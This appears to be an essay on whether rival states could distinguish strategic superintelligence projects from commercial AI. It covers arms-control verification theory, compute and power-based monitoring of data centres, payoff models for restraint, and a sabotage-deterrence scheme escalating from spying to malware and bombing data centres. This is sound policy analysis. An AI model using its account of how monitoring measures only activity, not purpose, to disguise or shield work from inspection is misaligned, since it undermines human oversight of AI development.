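In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that the decisive moment could come years before output accelerated. Kokotajlo was mainly concerned with the point after which people can no longer prevent an AI catastrophe, but the reasoning also applies to a state's victory over a rival. A new technology raises output only after firms across the world have adopted it, which takes much longer than disabling an opponent. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output didn't grow much faster until the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo presented this as a possibility and accepted that growth might come first.

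The disagreement is partly about how fast AI output grows. Suppose AI can replace human labour completely, and total output is human output, fixed at 1, plus AI output. If AI output triples each year, it takes four years to grow from about 0.01 to 1, which roughly doubles the total. The next year, AI output grows from 1 to 3 and the total doubles again, so the four-year doubling comes only just before the one-year doubling. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 0.125 to 1.25. The total has risen by only about 12% over the previous four years, which gives little warning.

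Christiano replied to Kokotajlo that AI products take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so each generation could affect the economy before a much better one replaced it. Even so, Christiano later put the probability that a one-year doubling would come first at 40% to 50%, up from 30%.

If Christiano's original forecast is right, slightly weaker systems would already have the economy booming when a secret decisive system appeared, so the economy would lose relatively little from the secrecy. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the government could win before civilians had gained much from AI, and nearly all of the benefit would depend on what the government did next.

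Later events partly support both arguments. Mythos Preview had close competitors within weeks, as Christiano's view of technology would suggest, and Fable 5 reached an enormous number of users almost at once, which weakens the case for a long delay in adoption. But AI could break into simulated company networks, and had alarmed the US government, while world output was still growing at about 3% a year. That fits Kokotajlo's claim that strategic effects can come first, although defeating a nuclear power would take far more than the ability to hack a company.

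The June order also showed that Christiano's forecast assumes developers will be free to sell the systems that come just before the decisive one. A government that withheld those systems too could prevent the early growth, even if the technology could produce it.

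## Could rivals tell a strategic project from a commercial one?

Rivals could probably detect a project large enough to build superintelligence, as long as training requires enormous data centres. They would find it much harder to tell whether the project was strategic or commercial, since both would need the same chips, methods and researchers. A treaty could avoid this problem by banning superintelligence whatever its purpose, but governments would then give up its economic benefits as well.

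Suppose the United States and China agreed not to build superintelligence for strategic competition but let companies keep improving commercial models. Each government would worry that the other was continuing its project under a company's name. A government that kept its word could lose everything to one that cheated, so neither could safely comply without a way to check on the other.

### Distinguishability and integration

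Arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the success or failure of arms control agreements by two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two are harder to tell apart. Integration is how deeply a country has built the technology into its economy and armed forces. When it is more deeply integrated, inspectors learn more about things the agreement doesn't cover, such as trade secrets or weak points in other weapons.

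Agreements should therefore work best for technologies that are easy to distinguish and have few uses, because inspection shows whether a state is complying and reveals little else. They should work worst for technologies that are hard to distinguish and used everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

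During the Cold War, long-range missiles became easier to limit once they looked different from space rockets. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and satellites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American analysts could tell them apart, so Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles. Better reconnaissance satellites and a more even balance of forces also helped.

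Anti-satellite weapons are an example of the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the talks of 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. By then, armed forces and many companies relied on satellites, so close inspection would have exposed valuable secrets. Those talks failed, as did two later attempts in the 1980s.

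A technology can fail one test and still be controllable. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet many states accept international inspectors at their nuclear sites, because inspectors learn little about tanks, aircraft or the wider economy from touring an enrichment plant. The evidence for the theory is thin at the extremes, however, as Vaynman and Volpe found only two favourable cases and five in the dead zone.

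### Superintelligence as a possible exception

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and both armies and companies will use it widely. But they argue that a project to develop superintelligence would pass both.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be distinguishable because it would need the largest data centres, filled with chips that outsiders could identify as AI chips. Rivals could watch the construction by satellite, which wouldn't reveal anything they couldn't already see. The project would also not be integrated, since no company or army can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. A government could protect its other secrets by training the system in a separate cluster, away from the computers that run its military AI. They add that the project would be harder to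 recognise if developers learned to spread one training run across many smaller sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required.

This argument explains how rivals could tell large projects from small ones. They couldn't use it to tell whether a project was strategic or commercial, because a company that wanted to sell superintelligence would need equally large data centres. The argument therefore supports a ban on all superintelligence projects, which is roughly what Katzke and Futerman propose, but knowing a project's size wouldn't help rivals enforce a ban that exempted companies.

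Vaynman and Volpe's theory still places artificial general intelligence in the "dead zone", where arms control is hardest. They expect it to improve existing weapons and industries, as electricity did, and the leading powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. Katzke and Futerman instead adopt the assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would bring a sudden and decisive military advantage. If AI spreads gradually through the military and the economy, there may be no separate strategic project for rivals to inspect.

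### Where useful AI ends

Cousin_it, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong, objected to Katzke and Futerman's argument on the grounds that there is no sharp line between useful AI and superintelligence. If each commercial model is a little more capable than the last, a company can approach superintelligence without starting a project that looks different from its ordinary business.

How companies trained and sold models in 2026 mostly supports this objection. Claude Mythos Preview learned to hack as a by-product of its training, so an inspector watching that training might have seen only a company improving a model's programming. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from a single training run, and an inspector could not have told from that run which customers would get which safeguards.

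Developments in 2026 also weaken the claim that a superintelligence project would not be integrated. A model still in training has no users, but its predecessors do, and it shares their methods, engineers and often their data centres. An inspector who learned enough to judge the new model would also learn secrets behind products that companies sell worldwide and that the Pentagon is building into its battle management systems. Training new models on separate clusters would reduce this exposure, but companies could no longer move chips freely between training and serving customers.

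Katzke and Futerman make a stronger argument about size, because the electricity needed for Epoch AI's Apollo-sized training run would be hard to hide. A treaty needs only a quantity that both sides can measure, not a natural boundary. The range of a missile varies continuously, yet in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

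Computing power is the obvious quantity to limit for AI, but a fixed limit would soon be too high. If software keeps improving at its recent pace, a limit of 10²⁷ operations per training run would have to halve every six months to keep models at the same level of ability. After three years it would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly less than OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, and many more organisations could afford a run of that size.

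Diplomats have not yet distinguished strategic AI projects from commercial ones. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. But Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording but continued to use "artificial intelligence" itself. Negotiators who wanted to ban superintelligence but permit chatbots would first need separate terms for the two.

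### What outsiders can recognise at each stage

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, extends Vaynman and Volpe's theory by looking separately at each stage of an AI system's development. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, rates how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian purposes:

| Stage | What outsiders examine | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training data | Low |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
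| Inputs | Computing power | Low to medium |
| Trained model | Range of abilities | Falls as the model becomes more general |
| Complete system | Software | Medium |
| Complete system | Hardware | High |
| Deployment | Differences between military and civilian versions | Rises as the versions become more specialised |

These ratings are judgements, but the reasons behind them are sound. Pretraining data is too broad to reveal much about a developer's intentions. The smaller datasets used for fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) reveal more. A collection of missile photographs, for example, suggests a military purpose. But fine-tuning takes little compute, so a government could train a model on civilian data and fine-tune it for military use after the inspectors had left.

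Hardware is easier to recognise because it can do fewer things. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but is much less effective against longer-range ones. Hickey says that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy it near Russia because it threatened Iran's missiles more than Russia's. A more general system that could learn to stop long-range missiles too would have been less reassuring.

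Outsiders can therefore recognise a military system most easily when it is nearly ready for use. That may be early enough for a treaty on armed drones, but it could be too late for a system that brings a decisive advantage. A system that attacks computer networks may never need distinctive hardware.

*The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, goes further than Hickey and treats military and civilian AI as inseparable and verification as impossible. That is nearly true of a general model, but too strong for AI as a whole. A missile's targeting software is easy to tell from an accounting program once someone can examine it. Uranium enrichment shows that states can sometimes verify an agreement even when the military and civilian technologies are the same.

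Vaynman and Volpe think governments could deliberately make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Governments did this unintentionally with missiles when they moved them into silos. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, whose members would put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and require them to explain their decisions. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets.

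The proposal suits weapons that a government is willing to show, since visible weapons can deter an enemy. A government secretly seeking a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to leave out the watermark. Vaynman and Volpe reply that common standards make cheating more difficult, and point out that Iran's earlier commitments to transparency made its nuclear work harder to hide. But a government could disguise a strategic AI project as an ordinary software business, which Iran couldn't do with a secret enrichment plant.

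### What monitoring can measure

Distant observers can learn little about what a data centre is doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, calculates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that load, but the survey cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more, and the true number is probably higher. The most distinctive traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, where outsiders can't see it.

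Monitoring works better if the owner cooperates. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which makes their power use rise and fall together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a simple power meter can detect such training even when the owner has declared that the chips are only running finished models (inference).

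*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check the owner's declarations in more detail. A monitor records a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The owner must later show that the declared work accounts for that traffic, so hidden work would leave a mismatch. The monitor wouldn't need to trust the owner's chips. However, the method doesn't determine which kinds of work a treaty should allow.

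All of these methods measure activity, not purpose. A training run for a military strategist and one for a business assistant could produce the same power readings. The methods could help enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but not a ban on training for strategic reasons.

Even a ban on training would miss some dangerous work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that it is much easier to verify whether anyone is creating a new AI than to verify that existing AIs aren't doing research towards superintelligence. The draft treats this as manageable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up such research much. That judgement now looks dated, since the models that solved AISI's hardest cyber range in 2026 designed their own experiments and built their own tools.

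### The price of restraint

How reliable monitoring has to be depends on what states would gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman describe the decision whether to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that neither builds it but would go ahead if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

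Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%, so even very unreliable monitoring could be good enough.

These numbers don't include a separate economic benefit from superintelligence. Suppose that any state that builds it gains an extra benefit, e, beyond what permitted AI would provide. Racing is then worth 1 + e + p, and restraint is better only if

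p > (1 + e) / 9.

If e is 2, a state needs to be at least 33% confident in its rival's restraint. If e is 5, it needs to be 67% confident, and if e is 8 or more, no amount of monitoring makes restraint the better choice. These numbers are illustrative, but if the other payoffs stay the same, a treaty needs better monitoring as the economic value rises.

Economic value also makes monitoring harder. A project with no commercial use would be conspicuous because it would buy vast numbers of chips and have nothing to sell. If the system could also write software and design drugs, a company could justify every chip and power station as an investment in future products. A more economically valuable project would therefore be easier to disguise as a business, and the government would also lose more by giving it up.

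A purely strategic project would be easier to give up than a commercial one, but rivals would not always find it more easily. A large one would stand out because it had no customers. An inspector who examined a small network trained only to recognise missile trucks would easily see its military purpose, but the network might run on a few chips in an ordinary office.

A treaty that allowed as much useful AI as possible could reduce what countries give up by restraining themselves. The draft treaty does this by letting chip production and use continue under monitoring. But the permitted chips could run models that do AI research, which the draft describes as hard to verify.

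### Choosing targets for sabotage

States might try to stop one another without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then use malware against the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Fear of this response would deter states from trying, much as fear of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attacks.

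A nuclear strike is usually easy to recognise, but a saboteur has to identify the right project before the dangerous system is finished, when it may still look like a commercial one. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they can spare data centres that only run consumer services. AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's code and report only whether the site was creating a dangerous model. But if a company trains its next model in the same data centre that serves its customers, a saboteur can't attack the training without disrupting the service.

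Even with good intelligence, rivals could make many mistakes, because strategic projects would be rare. Suppose that one of 50 large data centres houses a strategic project, and that a rival's analysts identify such a project 90% of the time but also wrongly suspect 10% of commercial sites. On average, they would suspect about five commercial sites, and usually the real project too. Each suspected site would have only about a 16% chance of being the strategic project.

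*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that this form of deterrence is stable only if states can see into one another's projects and sabotage them. Both are probably possible while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Each project's security would also have to stop terrorists but not rival governments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that the arrangement will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making advanced AI easier to build. It adds that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it.

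Mistaken beliefs could be as dangerous as real projects. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the strategist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government that thought a commercial laboratory was about to achieve a decisive advantage might attack it, especially if it expected its role to stay secret, since the victim couldn't easily retaliate against an unknown attacker. Mueller advises the country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military potential of its AI.

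The threat of sabotage could give even a government that cared only about victory a strategic reason to find commercial customers for its system. A project with no civilian users, on a remote military base, would be the easiest to identify as strategic, and attacking it would have the fewest repercussions. If the data centre also served hospitals and banks in many countries, a rival would be less sure of its purpose and would risk far more anger by disabling it.
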